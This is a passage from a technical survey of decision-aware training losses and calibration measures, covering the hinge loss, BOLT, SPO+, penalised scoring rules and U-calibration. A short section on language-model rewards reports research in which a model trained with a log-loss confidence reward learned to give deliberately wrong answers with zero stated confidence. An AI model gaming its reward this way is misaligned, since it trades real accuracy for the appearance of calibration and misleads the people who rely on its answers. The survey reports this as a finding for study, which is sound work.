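### The hinge loss

A surrogate loss is one that is easier to minimise than the decision cost but leads to the same decisions. The best-known example is the hinge loss, which support vector machines use. The model outputs a score F instead of a probability, and the doctor orders a biopsy if F is positive. With costs that match a threshold t, the loss is

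(1 − t) · max(0, 1 − F) when y = 1, and t · max(0, 1 + F) when y = 0.

Unlike the step, the hinge loss has a slope wherever the decision is wrong. For scores between −1 and 1, its expected value is a constant plus (t − η) · F. If the true risk η is above t, the expected loss falls as F rises and reaches its minimum at F = 1. If η is below t, the minimum is at F = −1. Minimising the expected hinge loss therefore gives the correct decision in both cases.

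A classifier trained this way does not give a probability. At a threshold of 0.2, men with true risks of 21% and 95% both get a score of 1, and men with risks of 1% and 19% both get −1. The S-shaped function of logistic regression would turn these scores into 73% and 27%. Because 27% is above the threshold, a doctor who treated it as the true risk would order biopsies for men who should not have them. If the hospital changed its threshold to 0.4, it would have to train a new model.

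The hinge loss also limits the regret when training stops short of the minimum. Suppose η is above t but the score is negative, so the doctor wrongly sends the man home, with regret η − t. The excess hinge loss is (1 − F) · (η − t) for scores between −1 and 0, and even larger for scores below −1, so it is always greater than the regret. Driving the excess hinge loss to zero therefore drives the regret to zero. A surrogate with this property is called Bayes consistent.

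Log-loss is also Bayes consistent, at every threshold at once, because it is minimized at q = η. The theory therefore gives no reason to prefer the hinge loss when the model is flexible and data are plentiful. When the model family is restricted, neither loss is guaranteed to select the model with the lowest decision cost.

### BOLT

The Bayes error is the lowest misclassification rate any classifier can achieve. With two classes, it is the average of the smaller of η and 1 − η. *BOLT* (Tavasoli Naeini, Bereyhi and colleagues, 2025) trains classifiers by minimising an upper bound on this error, derived from a measure of how much the class distributions differ. For two classes, the resulting loss is the absolute error |y − p|, where p is the model's output, between 0 and 1. The loss is therefore p when y = 0 and 1 − p when y = 1. An earlier section used the absolute error as an example of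 an improper loss.

The expected loss for one case, η · (1 − p) + (1 − η) · p, is a weighted average of η and 1 − η, so it can't be lower than the smaller of the two. The average loss of any model is therefore at least the Bayes error, and equals it if p is 1 wherever η is above 0.5 and 0 wherever η is below 0.5. The best output is thus a decision rather than an estimate of η, as with the hinge loss. Tavasoli Naeini and colleagues show that their loss is half the hinge loss of a score restricted to between −1 and 1.

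They compared this loss with log-loss on five standard datasets, using the same network and training schedule for both losses. Three of the datasets contain images and two contain reviews to classify as positive or negative.

| Dataset | Accuracy with log-loss | Accuracy with BOLT |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 91.9% | 93.3% |
| MNIST | 99.3% | 99.5% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 91.6% | 92.6% |
| IMDb | 91.8% | 92.8% |
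| SST-2 | 89.9% | 91.3% |

BOLT was more accurate every time. The figures are averages over five runs, but the paper does not report the spread between runs, so it is hard to say how reliable a difference of 0.2 points is. The comparison also uses accuracy, the measure that BOLT targets, so a hospital with a threshold of 0.2 would learn little from it.

Confident mistakes have little effect on training with this loss. If p is the logistic sigmoid of a score, the gradient of the loss with respect to that score has magnitude p(1 − p). For a case with y = 1 and p = 0.01, that is about 0.01, compared with 0.99 for log-loss. The small gradient may help when some labels are wrong, but it can also slow learning. In a test where the researchers removed some of a network's connections during training, BOLT's accuracy was 85.2% after ten epochs, compared with 91.3% for log-loss. By the end of training,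 BOLT's accuracy was slightly higher, at 92.7% compared with 92.5%.

With more than two classes, the bound is looser. BOLT takes the classes in a fixed order and compares each one with all the earlier classes combined. Suppose three diseases have probabilities of 35%, 25% and 40%, in that order. The third is the most likely, but its 40% is less than the combined 60% for the first two, so the best BOLT model rejects it and chooses the first. The model would have chosen the most likely disease if it had come first. Tavasoli Naeini and colleagues prove that this effect at most doubles the error rate.

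### Choosing which classifier to use

Some systems must choose which of several classifiers to run on each case. Suppose a wrong answer has a cost of 1. A small language model might answer a question incorrectly 20% of the time and cost almost nothing to run, while a large one might be wrong 5% of the time and cost 0.10 to run. The expected cost is about 0.20 for the small model and 0.05 + 0.10 = 0.15 for the large one, so the system should use the large model. For an easier question that the small model gets wrong only 10% of the time, the system should use the small one.

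*Bayes-Consistent Losses for Adaptive Inference in Classification* (Liu, Regol et al., 2026) presents a loss for training classifiers together with the router that chooses between them, so that each classifier can specialise in the cases it will receive. The target is 1 for a wrong answer plus the cost of running the chosen classifier. Both parts are step functions of the scores, since a small change to a score usually changes neither the answer nor the choice of classifier.

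Their surrogate lets the router divide each case between the classifiers in proportions that add up to 1, and averages the classifiers' losses in those proportions. Each classifier's loss is a hinge loss for K classes plus K/(K − 1) times its running cost. The factor K/(K − 1) is there because the hinge loss of a confident wrong answer is also K/(K − 1), so the balance between errors and running costs stays the same. For T classifiers, the paper proves that

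regret ≤ T · (K − 1) · excess surrogate loss.

With three classifiers and four possible answers, the factor is 9, so an excess loss of 0.001 guarantees a regret of at most 0.009. The paper also proves a bound for cascades, which run the classifier with the lowest cost first and decide after each one whether to continue. Cascades are harder to analyze because the decision to stop depends on how good the later decisions will be.

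Both bounds measure the excess from the minimum over all possible classifiers and routers. If the ones actually used are too simple to get near that minimum, the excess loss stays large and the bound guarantees little about the decisions.

### Gradients through an optimisation problem

Many decisions are more complicated than choosing one of a few actions. For example, a delivery company predicts the travel time on every road and then uses a program called a solver to find the fastest route. Decision-focused learning trains the prediction model on the quality of the solver's decision. *Decision-Focused Learning* (Mandi, Kotary and colleagues, 2024) surveys the field.

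Training a neural network this way requires multiplying three slopes: how the cost changes with the decision, how the decision changes with the predictions, and how the predictions change with the network's weights. The second slope is a problem because it is usually zero, since a small change in the predicted travel times rarely changes the fastest route, and it is undefined where the route switches. The same is true of every linear program, a problem with a linear objective and linear constraints, because its solution can always be chosen from a finite number of corner points.

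The survey's example of the problem is a choice between two items whose true values are 2.5 and 3. A model predicts the values, and the solver picks the item with the higher prediction. Predictions of 1.5 and 3 have the same squared error as predictions of 2.5 and 2, but the first pair leads to the right choice and the second leads to the wrong one, with a regret of 0.5.

One remedy is to smooth the decision by letting the solver take a share of each item instead of picking one, with larger shares for higher predictions. The softmax, a common smoothing function, turns predictions of 2.5 and 2 into shares of 62% and 38%. The regret is then 0.62 × 0.5 = 0.31, and raising the second prediction lowers it gradually. Other methods add random noise to the predictions and average the resulting decisions, which also makes the regret change gradually. If the original problem is smooth and strictly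 convex, it needs no smoothing, because one can calculate how its solution changes with the predictions.

Elmachtoub and Grigas's SPO+ loss leaves the solver alone and replaces the regret with a convex upper bound. Let v be the true values, u the predicted ones, and z a decision, written as a list with a 1 for each chosen item and a 0 for each of the others. If z* is the best decision for the true values, then

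SPO+ = max over z of (2u − v) · z − 2u · z* + v · z*.

In the example, this loss equals max(0, 0.5 − 2g), where g is the predicted gap, the second prediction minus the first. It is a hinge loss and is zero when the predicted gap is at least half the true gap.

Gupta and Huang derive their directional-gradient losses from a different observation. Let V(u) be the value that the solver expects from its best decision, which here is the higher of the two predictions. If we add a tiny multiple of the true values to the predictions, V rises at a rate equal to the true value of the chosen item. We can estimate this rate by moving the predictions a small distance h in the opposite direction:

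estimated value of the decision = [V(u) − V(u − h · v)] / h.

Suppose the predictions are 2.8 and 2.9 and h is 1. Then V(u) is 2.9. Subtracting the true values from the predictions leaves 0.3 and −0.1, so V(u − v) is 0.3. The estimate is 2.9 − 0.3 = 2.6, which is 0.4 below the value of the best item, so the training loss is 0.4. The true regret is zero because the solver picks the right item, but the loss is positive because the two predictions are close.

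| Predicted values | Squared error | Regret | SPO+ | Directional-gradient loss (h = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 and 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 and 3 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2.8 and 2.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| 2.5 and 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |

The directional-gradient loss is 0.5 when the predicted gap is negative, falls steadily as the gap grows from 0 to h/2, and is zero after that. A smaller h brings the loss closer to the true regret but leaves fewer cases on the sloping part. The wrong choice in the last row is on the flat part, so it contributes nothing to training. Gupta and Huang also describe a version that estimates the rate from both directions, which centres the sloping part on a gap of zero. SPO+ keeps its slope however wrong the predictions are, but a few very bad predictions can dominate the average.

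SPO+ can also lead to the wrong decisions. In the biopsy problem, the formula gives max(0, 1 + t − 2q) for a man with cancer and max(0, 2q − t) for a man without. If the threshold t is 0.2, a man with a 30% risk should have a biopsy. Predicting his true risk has an expected loss of 0.46, but predicting 10% has the minimum expected loss, 0.30, so training would lead the doctor to send him home. The two parts of the loss are equally steep whatever the costs are, so the best prediction depends on whether the risk is above 50% rather than above the threshold. The proof that SPO+ is consistent doesn't cover this case because, as Gupta and Huang note, it assumes that outcomes are distributed symmetrically around their average, and a yes-or-no outcome with a 30% chance is distributed asymmetrically.

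The ramp doesn't have this fault, because its flat ends are at the true costs of the two actions. Gupta and Huang prove that if h shrinks as the sample grows, minimising their loss leads to the best decisions available within the family, even when the family is misspecified. The proof assumes that the predictions are spread out smoothly instead of piling up at one value. The loss isn't convex, however, so training may stop at a poor solution. They argue that this matters little for neural networks, whose training isn't convex anyway.

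SPO+ still does well in practice. Gupta and Huang cite a comparison of many such methods in which it was best or nearly best on every benchmark. However, all the methods that use a solver are slow, because each training step requires solving an optimisation problem for every case. This is quick for two items but can take too long for a large routing problem.

### Adding the decision cost to a strictly proper loss

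Training a model only on decision cost doesn't preserve its probabilities, but adding the decision cost to a strictly proper loss does. If the true distribution is p, any other prediction has a higher expected strictly proper loss and, because the decision cost is proper, an expected decision cost at least as high. Only p therefore minimizes the expected sum. When the outcome is yes-or-no and the strictly proper loss is log-loss, adding the decision cost adds a spike to the weight function at the doctor's threshold.

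The spike alone would not help much in training, because its slope is still zero almost everywhere. Raeth and Ludwig (2026) avoid this problem in *Decision-Aware Training for Sample-Based Generative Models* by considering actions on a continuous scale, such as how much electricity a wind farm promises to deliver. A small change in the forecast then changes the best action slightly, by an amount they can calculate.

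Their models forecast a quantity such as wind speed by generating many possible values. The usual training loss for such models is the energy score. For a single quantity, it is the average distance between the generated values and the outcome, minus half the average distance between pairs of generated values. It is strictly proper. The combined loss is

(1 − k) · energy score + k · cost of the best action under the forecast,

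where k is a weight from 0 up to, but not including, 1.

In a simulated test, the outcome was near either 0 or 2.5, and values above 1 were dangerous. Models trained on the energy score alone gave the dangerous outcomes too little probability. As k rose to 0.95, this error shrank and the chosen actions came closer to the best ones. Training on the decision cost alone still led to good actions, but the forecasts no longer resembled the true distribution.

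#### Wind power and frost

The wind test used data from an offshore site in the North Sea. An operator commits six hours ahead to delivering a fraction a of full power. The cost is −a plus 5 times the square of any shortfall. Turbines shut down in very strong wind, which happened in about 5% of the observations. When they do, a promise of full power has a cost of 4.

With k = 0.9, one of the two types of model improved in these strong winds, where its energy score fell by 12% and its decision cost by 11%. It became slightly worse at the wind speeds where turbines run steadily at full power, and its decision cost over all wind speeds hardly changed. The other type was already accurate in strong winds and improved consistently there only when the shortfall penalty was twice as high.

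The decision cost can't correct a forecast when small changes to it leave the decision the same. Suppose the turbines will run at full power unless they shut down, and the forecast gives a shutdown a probability of s. If the operator promises a fraction a of full power, the expected cost is −a + 5sa², so the best promise is 1/(10s), or full power if s is 10% or less. A model that predicts 5% when the truth is 30% leads the operator to promise full power. Raising the prediction to 6% would not change that promise, so the slope of the decision cost is zero again, and only the energy score can correct the error. Raeth and Ludwig describe this effect for any action at the end of its permitted range.

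They also forecast temperatures in Berlin for someone deciding how much to spend on frost protection. Frost occurred in about a quarter of the observations, so it already had plenty of weight in the energy score. Adding the decision cost to the training loss left the average cost almost unchanged and made the energy score worse, but in one setting it improved "decision calibration", the agreement between the predicted and actual costs, by about 15%.

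That improvement is hard to interpret because Raeth and Ludwig measure decision calibration by the average absolute difference between the two costs in each case. Even a perfect forecast has a positive difference, since the outcome of a single night is uncertain. An average absolute error can also be lowest for a prediction that isn't the true average. The clearest benefit in these experiments is for rare events with a high cost. A user has to find a suitable k by trial and error.

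### Penalties for misclassification

Adding a penalty for every wrong classification is a special case of the combined loss. In *Superior Scoring Rules for Probabilistic Evaluation of Single-Label Multi-Class Classification Tasks*, Ahmadian, Ghatee and Wahlström (2024) propose this penalty for choosing between models. They start from two predictions for a case that belongs to the second of three classes.

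| Prediction | Most probable class | Brier score | Log-loss | Brier score with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.33, 0.34, 0.33 | Correct | 0.653 | 1.079 | 0.653 |
| 0.51, 0.49, 0 | Wrong | 0.520 | 0.713 | 1.187 |

The Brier score (here the sum of the squared errors for all three classes) and the log-loss are both better for the second prediction, although only the first leads to the correct class. Ahmadian and colleagues call a loss "superior" if every correct classification scores better than every wrong one. To achieve this with c classes, they add (c − 1)/c to the Brier score, or log c to the log-loss, whenever the most probable class is wrong.

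Whether superiority is desirable depends on the use. The second prediction gives the true class a 49% chance and rightly rules out the third class, which could be more valuable to a doctor than three nearly equal probabilities. The penalty makes sense if the user will always pick the most probable class and all mistakes are equally bad.

The researchers trained a network on nine datasets, mostly from motion sensors, and used each loss to decide which epoch's model to keep or when to stop. They judged these models by the F1 score, which combines the share of a class's true members that the model finds with the share of its positive classifications that are right. The penalised Brier score led to a higher F1 score in all 18 comparisons, by 0.03 to 7.1 percentage points. The penalised log-loss also led to a higher F1 score in all 18. But the F1 score depends only on the final classifications,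 so a criterion that counts misclassifications has a built-in advantage.

#### How large the penalty has to be

A later paper by one of the same researchers, Ahmadian (2026), in *Minimal Superior Penalties*, works out how large the penalty has to be. The worst Brier score for a correct classification is (c − 1)/c, when all classes are almost equally probable. The best score for a wrong one is ½, when the true class and one other class have almost 50% each. The penalty only has to close the gap between them:

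(c − 1)/c − ½ = (c − 2)/(2c).

For log-loss, the corresponding gap is log c − log 2. With three classes, the Brier penalty needs to be only slightly above 0.167, a quarter of the original 0.667. With two classes, the gap is zero because both losses already score every correct classification better than every wrong one.

Ahmadian also repairs the proof that the penalised losses are strictly proper. A forecaster who reports the true probabilities is penalised whenever a less probable class occurs, but the original proof assumed that such a forecaster is never penalised. The result still holds because the penalty is the cost of a decision and is therefore proper, but it requires a fixed rule for ties. If a tie counted as correct for every tied class, a forecaster could avoid all penalties by giving every class the same probability. When the true probabilities are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, reporting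 equal probabilities would then give a lower expected loss than reporting the true ones once the penalty exceeds 0.093.

The new paper also changes how we should interpret the earlier experiments. Their code averaged the squared errors over the classes instead of summing them, but kept the penalty the same. With 13 classes, this made the penalty 28 times as large as necessary. That brought the criterion close to a simple count of errors, so the gains in F1 score are little evidence of superiority.

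Ahmadian's experiment compared a penalty just above the minimum with the original penalty on four versions each of two ten-class image datasets. Because the penalty has no slope, the experiment trained the networks on log-loss and used the penalised losses only to select the epoch. For the Brier score, the smaller penalty gave an average F1 score 0.0036 lower, with a 95% interval from 0.0092 lower to 0.0020 higher. The scores were identical in five of the eight cases. For log-loss, the average was 0.0034 lower, with an interval that also included zero. Neither penalty was clearly better, and eight cases from two datasets are too few to rule out a small difference.

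### Rewards for language models

Developers often use reinforcement learning to train language models to answer questions, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. This reward is also a step function, but it doesn't cause the zero-gradient problem. The model samples its answers from its output probabilities, so its average reward changes smoothly with those probabilities.

The reward encourages guessing. A guess with a 10% chance of being right has an expected reward of 0.1, while "I don't know" has a reward of 0. It also gives a confident guess the same reward as a hesitant one.

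Damani and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, have the model state its confidence q along with its answer and subtract a Brier score from the reward. If a is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

a − (q − a)².

Suppose an answer has probability p of being correct. The best confidence to state is q = p, because the Brier score is proper. The expected reward is then p − p(1 − p) = p². This rises with p, so the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be correct.

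Replacing the Brier score with log-loss would break this second property. If the model stated its confidence honestly, its expected reward would be p minus the entropy of p, which is negative unless p is above about 65%. Below that level, the model would do better by giving a deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of 0, because the reward for that is 0.

Damani and colleagues observed this in a toy task where the model had to predict which of several options would come next. With log-loss, the model learned to answer nearly every question with an option that did not exist and a confidence of 0. Its calibration was almost perfect, but its accuracy was 0. With the Brier score, its accuracy was 34.4% and its expected calibration error was 0.02.

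*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) attributes the difference to the Brier score being bounded, but the weight of the penalty also matters. If the reward subtracted twice the Brier score, its expected value would be 2p² − p, which is negative for p between 0 and 50%, so deliberate errors would again get a higher reward. With a weight of 1 or less, the expected reward always rises with p. For log-loss, no positive weight is small enough to guarantee this, because entropy rises infinitely steeply from p = 0.

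#### Stated confidence targets

Another approach is to let the model decline to answer and to penalise wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, propose that tests of language models state a confidence target t in the instructions. A correct answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns none, and a wrong answer loses enough points that answering pays only when the model's chance of being right is above t. The break-even penalty is t/(1 − t), since p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t) is positive exactly when p exceeds t. Targets of 50% and 90% give penalties of 1 and 9. (For a target of 75% the paper lists a penalty of 2, but the formula gives 3.)

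This is the biopsy decision in another form. Multiplying the points by 1 − t gives a gain of 1 − t for a correct answer and a loss of t for a wrong one, which are the costs in L_t. Because the instructions state the target, one model can be best at every threshold. It only has to estimate accurately how likely its answer is to be right and compare that with the target.

Kalai and colleagues propose the confidence targets for tests, but developers can also train on them. According to *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026), Wu and colleagues tried this with targets in the prompt and reported that their method failed to learn different behaviour for different targets. The 2026 paper proposes a training method, called RLEC, that teaches a model to decide whether to answer or abstain based on the stated target. The user then needs no separate rule for turning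 a confidence into a decision, whereas a model trained with the Brier-based reward still requires one. However, an answer or an abstention shows only whether the model's confidence is above or below one target, while a stated probability, if calibrated, can be used with any threshold the user chooses later.

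## Training when the later decisions are unknown

A company that sells skin disease predictions to hospitals cannot tailor its training loss to one cost matrix, because hospitals offer different treatments and their cost matrices change when a new treatment becomes available. Zhao, Kim and colleagues (2021) use this example in *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions* to ask what a developer can guarantee to users whose cost matrices are unknown.

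The true probabilities would serve every user. Weaker guarantees differ in which users they cover and what they compare those users' decisions with. These differences can be seen in an example where half of a hospital's male patients have a 30% risk of cancer, the other half have a 70% risk, and four forecasters make the following predictions.

| Forecaster | Men with a 30% risk | Men with a 70% risk |
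|---|---|---|
| Extreme | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Cautious | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Scattered | 0.2 or 0.4, at random | 0.6 or 0.8, at random |
| Base rate | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The extreme, cautious and scattered forecasters all have an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.1, and the base-rate forecaster has an ECE of 0.

### Decision calibration

A doctor with a threshold of 0.5 makes the same decisions with the extreme, cautious and scattered forecasters, at an average cost of 0.15 per man. A doctor who trusts the forecaster expects a cost of 0.10 with the extreme one, 0.20 with the cautious one and 0.15 with the scattered one, so only the scattered forecaster gives the correct expected cost.

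Zhao and colleagues call a model decision-calibrated if such expectations are correct for a chosen set of cost functions. For every cost function C in the set, and every decision rule d that is the Bayes rule for some cost function in the set,

E[Σ q_h(x) · C(h, d(q(x)))] = E[C(y, d(q(x)))],

where the sum runs over the classes h. The left side is the cost that a user can work out from the predictions alone, and the right side is the actual cost. This is useful to a hospital that learns the outcomes late or never.

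The definition also guarantees that no user in the set would do better with another user's decision rule. A user's own Bayes rule has the lowest predicted cost, and the predicted costs of both rules are correct, so it also has the lowest actual cost.

The guarantee covers only the chosen set. The scattered forecaster is decision-calibrated for the doctor with a threshold of 0.5 because its errors cancel out among the men who get the same decision. A doctor with a threshold of 0.25 would send home only the men with a prediction of 0.2. Based on that prediction, the expected loss is 0.15 per man, but the actual average is 0.225.

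If the set contains every cost function, decision calibration is the same as full calibration, which is hard to check when there are many classes. With seven skin diseases and probabilities rounded to the nearest tenth, there are 8,008 possible predictions, and each needs enough cases to estimate seven frequencies. Zhao and colleagues therefore consider all users who choose between at most K actions. For any such user, the average prediction among the cases that get a given action must match the class frequencies among those cases. (With two classes this gains little. If every threshold is allowed, the averages must be right between any two thresholds, and that already amounts to full calibration.)

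Their recalibration algorithm repeats three steps:

1. Find the division of the predictions into K regions, one for each action, for which the average predictions are furthest from the observed frequencies.
2. Calculate the average error in each region.
3. Correct every prediction in a region by that region's average error.

For a tolerance of ε, the algorithm stops after a number of steps proportional to K/ε². The number of cases it needs grows only polynomially with the numbers of actions and classes, and recalibration increases the squared error by at most a small allowance for sampling. The search in the first step is difficult because the regions have sharp boundaries, so in practice the algorithm blurs them with a softmax.

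Zhao and colleagues tested this on HAM10000, a dataset of skin images in seven classes, with a network that was about 90% accurate. They drew 500 random loss functions for decisions among three actions and compared the predicted losses with the actual ones. After about five steps, both the average and the largest gap between the two were smaller than with Dirichlet calibration, an existing method. Accuracy rose by 0.40 percentage points. The decisions improved only slightly, so the main benefit was being able to predict their losses more accurately.

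The ImageNet experiment used photographs in up to 1,000 classes, with 40,000 images for recalibration and 10,000 for testing. With 1,000 classes, the gap still shrank, but by less, and the method needed more steps and overfitted more easily. Accuracy rose by 0.30%. Random cost functions test the method broadly, but they rarely resemble a hospital's costs, where missing a melanoma is far worse than treating a harmless mole.

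#### Extensions

Some decision losses depend nonlinearly on the outcome. For example, an investor may fear one large financial loss more than several small ones with the same total. Developers can handle such decision losses by describing each outcome with m features, but m may be enormous or infinite. *Dimension-Free Decision Calibration for Nonlinear Loss Functions* (Tang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) proves that if users always take the action with the lowest predicted decision loss, even checking decision calibration requires a number of cases that grows at least as fast as √m.

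They avoid this by assuming that users choose actions at random, with probabilities proportional to e^(−β · predicted cost). The number of cases needed then depends on the number of actions and the tolerance but not on m. Halving the tolerance requires about 16 times as many cases, compared with 64 for a version of the earlier algorithm adapted to finite samples. But under this assumption, with β = 10 and predicted costs of 0.2 and 0.3, a user would take the worse action 27% of the time. A larger β makes such choices rarer, but the guarantee then requires more data.

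A forecaster can also satisfy decision calibration when its errors cancel out. The scattered forecaster gets the average cost right for the doctor with a threshold of 0.5, but it underestimates the cost for men with predictions of 0.2 and overestimates it for men with predictions of 0.4. *Hierarchical Utility Calibration for Structured Multiclass Decisions* (2026) describes a stricter condition, utility calibration, which requires the average predicted utility to match the average actual utility within every range of predicted utility.

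### U-calibration

Kleinberg and colleagues cover every user whose costs are bounded, not just a chosen set, but they compare each user's decisions only with a weak alternative, taking the same action every time. A user's regret is the cost of following the forecasts minus the cost of the best fixed action, and the U-calibration error is the highest regret of any user. Below, regret is an average per case and all costs lie between 0 and 1.

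Suppose a missed cancer and an unnecessary biopsy both cost 1, and a referral costs 0.21 whether or not the man has cancer. The doctor sends a man home if his probability of cancer is below 0.21, orders a biopsy if it is above 0.79, and refers him in between. With the extreme forecaster, the doctor never refers anyone, and the average cost is 0.30. Referring everyone would cost 0.21, so the regret is 0.09. The regret approaches 0.1 as the cost of a referral falls towards 0.2, and no other user has a regret above 0.1.

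The cautious forecaster has a U-calibration error of zero. Its predictions lie between the 50% base rate and the true risks, so whenever a prediction changes the decision a doctor would make from the base rate alone, the true risk justifies the change.

#### Why one loss per threshold is enough

A user's costs can take infinitely many forms, but with two classes it is enough to check one simple family, the V-shaped losses. The V-shaped loss for threshold v has minimum expected loss M(η) = −|η − v|, whose graph is an upside-down V with its corner at v. This loss equals the threshold cost 2 · L_v plus an amount that depends only on the true class and so does not affect regret.

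By the mixture theorem, any user's loss is a weighted sum of threshold costs, and the user's regret is the same weighted sum of the regrets at those thresholds. If all costs are between 0 and 1, the slope of M is between −1 and 1. The weights are the drops in this slope, so they add up to at most 2. So each user's regret is at most twice the highest regret for a single L_t. For the extreme forecaster, the regret for one threshold cost approaches 0.05 just above a threshold of 0.2. The doctor who makes referrals has a second threshold near 0.8 with the same regret, which is why the doctor's total regret approaches 0.1.

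The regret at each threshold is easy to calculate. Let β now be the base rate, and let F1(t) and F0(t) be the fractions of men with and without cancer whose predictions are below t. If t is below β, the best fixed action is to order a biopsy for everyone, and following the forecasts instead has a regret of

β · (1 − t) · F1(t) − (1 − β) · t · F0(t).

The first term is the harm from missed cancers, and the second is the harm avoided by doing fewer biopsies. A similar formula applies above β. The regret is linear in t between neighbouring predictions, so a developer needs to check only the two sides of each prediction and the base rate. With four or more classes, no family with a fixed number of parameters can replace the full set of losses.

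A model can score well on one loss and still leave some decision-makers with high regret. In an earlier example, a model beat the base-rate forecast on both the Brier score and log-loss but led to worse decisions at a threshold of 0.25. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that, for any bounded proper loss, a forecaster can match the base-rate forecast on that loss and still do clearly worse than it on another.

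#### Forecasting in sequence

U-calibration was originally studied for a forecaster who predicts one event after another and assumes nothing about how the outcomes arise. Such a forecaster must choose predictions partly at random. Otherwise, an adversary could make the day dry whenever the forecast chance of rain was at least 50% and wet whenever it was lower.

Kleinberg and colleagues' algorithm, ForecastHedge, draws each forecast from a distribution centred near the fraction of past rounds in which the event happened. It chooses the distribution so that a user with any threshold takes each action with the same probability as if they ran Hedge, a standard learning algorithm that favours actions with good past results. Every user with bounded losses therefore gets Hedge's total regret, which is of order √T over T rounds, without running a learning algorithm.

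Someone who scores forecasts with the Brier score could do better than ForecastHedge by always predicting the past average, which achieves a total regret of order log T. *Toward Simultaneously Optimal Regret in U-Calibration* (Frongillo, Luo and colleagues, 2026) shows that ForecastHedge does not achieve this rate. If it never rains for 10,000 days, the algorithm still predicts rain with certainty on at least 12% of the first 100 or so days, on average, and its total Brier score is at least 12.

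One remedy for two classes is to predict, in round t, the average of past outcomes plus random noise whose variance shrinks roughly like 1/t. The noise adds only about log T to the total Brier score, but it is large enough to keep the regret near √T for every bounded proper loss. For more classes, each forecast can be drawn from an ellipsoid around the past average that stays inside the set of valid probabilities. The regret is then of order log T for every smooth bounded proper loss. This improvement doesn't extend to the biopsy decision, because a doctor who chooses between a few actions has a loss with jumps.

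A forecaster can have low regret against a fixed action and still forecast very poorly. Suppose it rains every day for 500 days and then never for the next 500, and the forecaster always predicts the past average. In the dry half, the predictions fall from 100% to 50%, so each is wrong by at least 50 percentage points. Kleinberg and colleagues show that as such a sequence gets longer, the average regret still goes to zero for every user.

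### Calibration decision loss

The cautious forecaster also shows that U-calibration does not measure how much recalibration could reduce the loss from decisions. Suppose a referral incurs a loss of 0.39. The doctor refers every man, because both 0.4 and 0.6 fall between the thresholds of 0.39 and 0.61. If the hospital recalibrated the predictions to 0.3 and 0.7, the doctor would send home the men at 0.3 and order biopsies for those at 0.7, and the average loss would fall from 0.39 to 0.30.

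*Calibration Error for Decision Making* (Hu and Wu, 2024) defines the calibration decision loss (CDL) as the most that any user with bounded costs could gain from perfect recalibration. For one user, this gain is the calibration regret from an earlier section. The cautious forecaster has a CDL of 0.1, which the gain approaches as the cost of a referral rises towards 0.4. The CDL is zero only for a calibrated model, and it is never lower than the U-calibration error, because perfectly recalibrated predictions always lead to decisions at least as good as the best fixed action.

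| Forecaster | ECE | Expected and actual cost at t = 0.5 | U-calibration error | CDL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme | 0.1 | 0.10 and 0.15 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Cautious | 0.1 | 0.20 and 0.15 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Scattered | 0.1 | 0.15 and 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Base rate | 0 | 0.25 and 0.25 | 0 | 0 |

The scattered forecaster has the same ECE as the extreme and cautious ones but half their CDL, because no single threshold lies between the prediction and the true rate for more than a quarter of the men.

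Hu and Wu prove that

ECE² ≤ CDL ≤ 2 · ECE.

The upper bound holds because the calibration regret at any one threshold is at most the ECE, as shown earlier, and the weights add up to at most 2. The lower bound comes from a user whose loss is the Brier score of the probability they report. Recalibration reduces this user's loss by an average of (c − q)², which is at least ECE².

The CDL can be much smaller than the ECE when the predictions are spread out. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (Gopalan and Hu, 2025) gives an example in which predictions range evenly from ε to 1 and each is too high by ε. With ε = 0.1, the ECE is 0.1, but the CDL is at most about 0.011. For any one threshold, only about a ninth of the predictions are close enough for the error to change the decision, and the average regret in those cases is 0.05.

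Forecasters who predict in sequence can also reduce the CDL faster than the ECE. Hu and Wu's algorithm guarantees an average CDL of order (log T)/√T over T rounds, whereas no algorithm can guarantee that the ECE shrinks faster than T^(−0.472).

### Checking the guarantee on a finite sample

Nobody can reliably estimate the CDL from a sample if the predictions can take any value, because each prediction occurs only once, so its observed rate is 0 or 1. Ferrer and Ramos raised the same problem about splitting the loss. In *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret*, Bairaktari, Hu and colleagues (2026) consider a perfectly calibrated model whose predictions are spread evenly between 1/3 and 2/3. Its true CDL is zero, but for a user whose loss is the Brier score, replacing each prediction with its outcome appears to reduce the loss by at least 1/9 per case, however large the sample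 is.

One way around this is to limit the relabellings. Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making*, define the CDL relative to a family of relabellings and work out which families make it possible to estimate. Smoothness is not enough. A relabelling can keep all its outputs close to 0.5 and cross that value many times in tiny waves, which lets it fit any pattern of outcomes for a user whose threshold is 0.5. (Błasiok and colleagues' post-processing gap avoids this problem because tiny changes in a prediction can barely change its Brier score.)

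Restricting relabellings to those that never decrease makes estimation possible, because each threshold then divides the predictions at a single point. Isotonic regression fits such a relabelling by sorting the cases by prediction and repeatedly merging neighbouring groups whose observed rates are in the wrong order. It minimises the Brier score, but Gopalan and colleagues also prove that, with enough data, the resulting curve is almost as good as the best non-decreasing relabelling for every bounded proper loss. A hospital can therefore recalibrate its model without knowing how its users weigh different errors.

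Bairaktari and colleagues object that choosing a family of relabellings is arbitrary, and that non-decreasing relabellings overlook overconfidence. Their example of overconfidence is unconvincing, because changing 20% to 30% and 80% to 70% is a non-decreasing relabelling. But non-decreasing relabellings would miss some of the possible gain if men with a prediction of 50% had cancer less often than men with a prediction of 30%.

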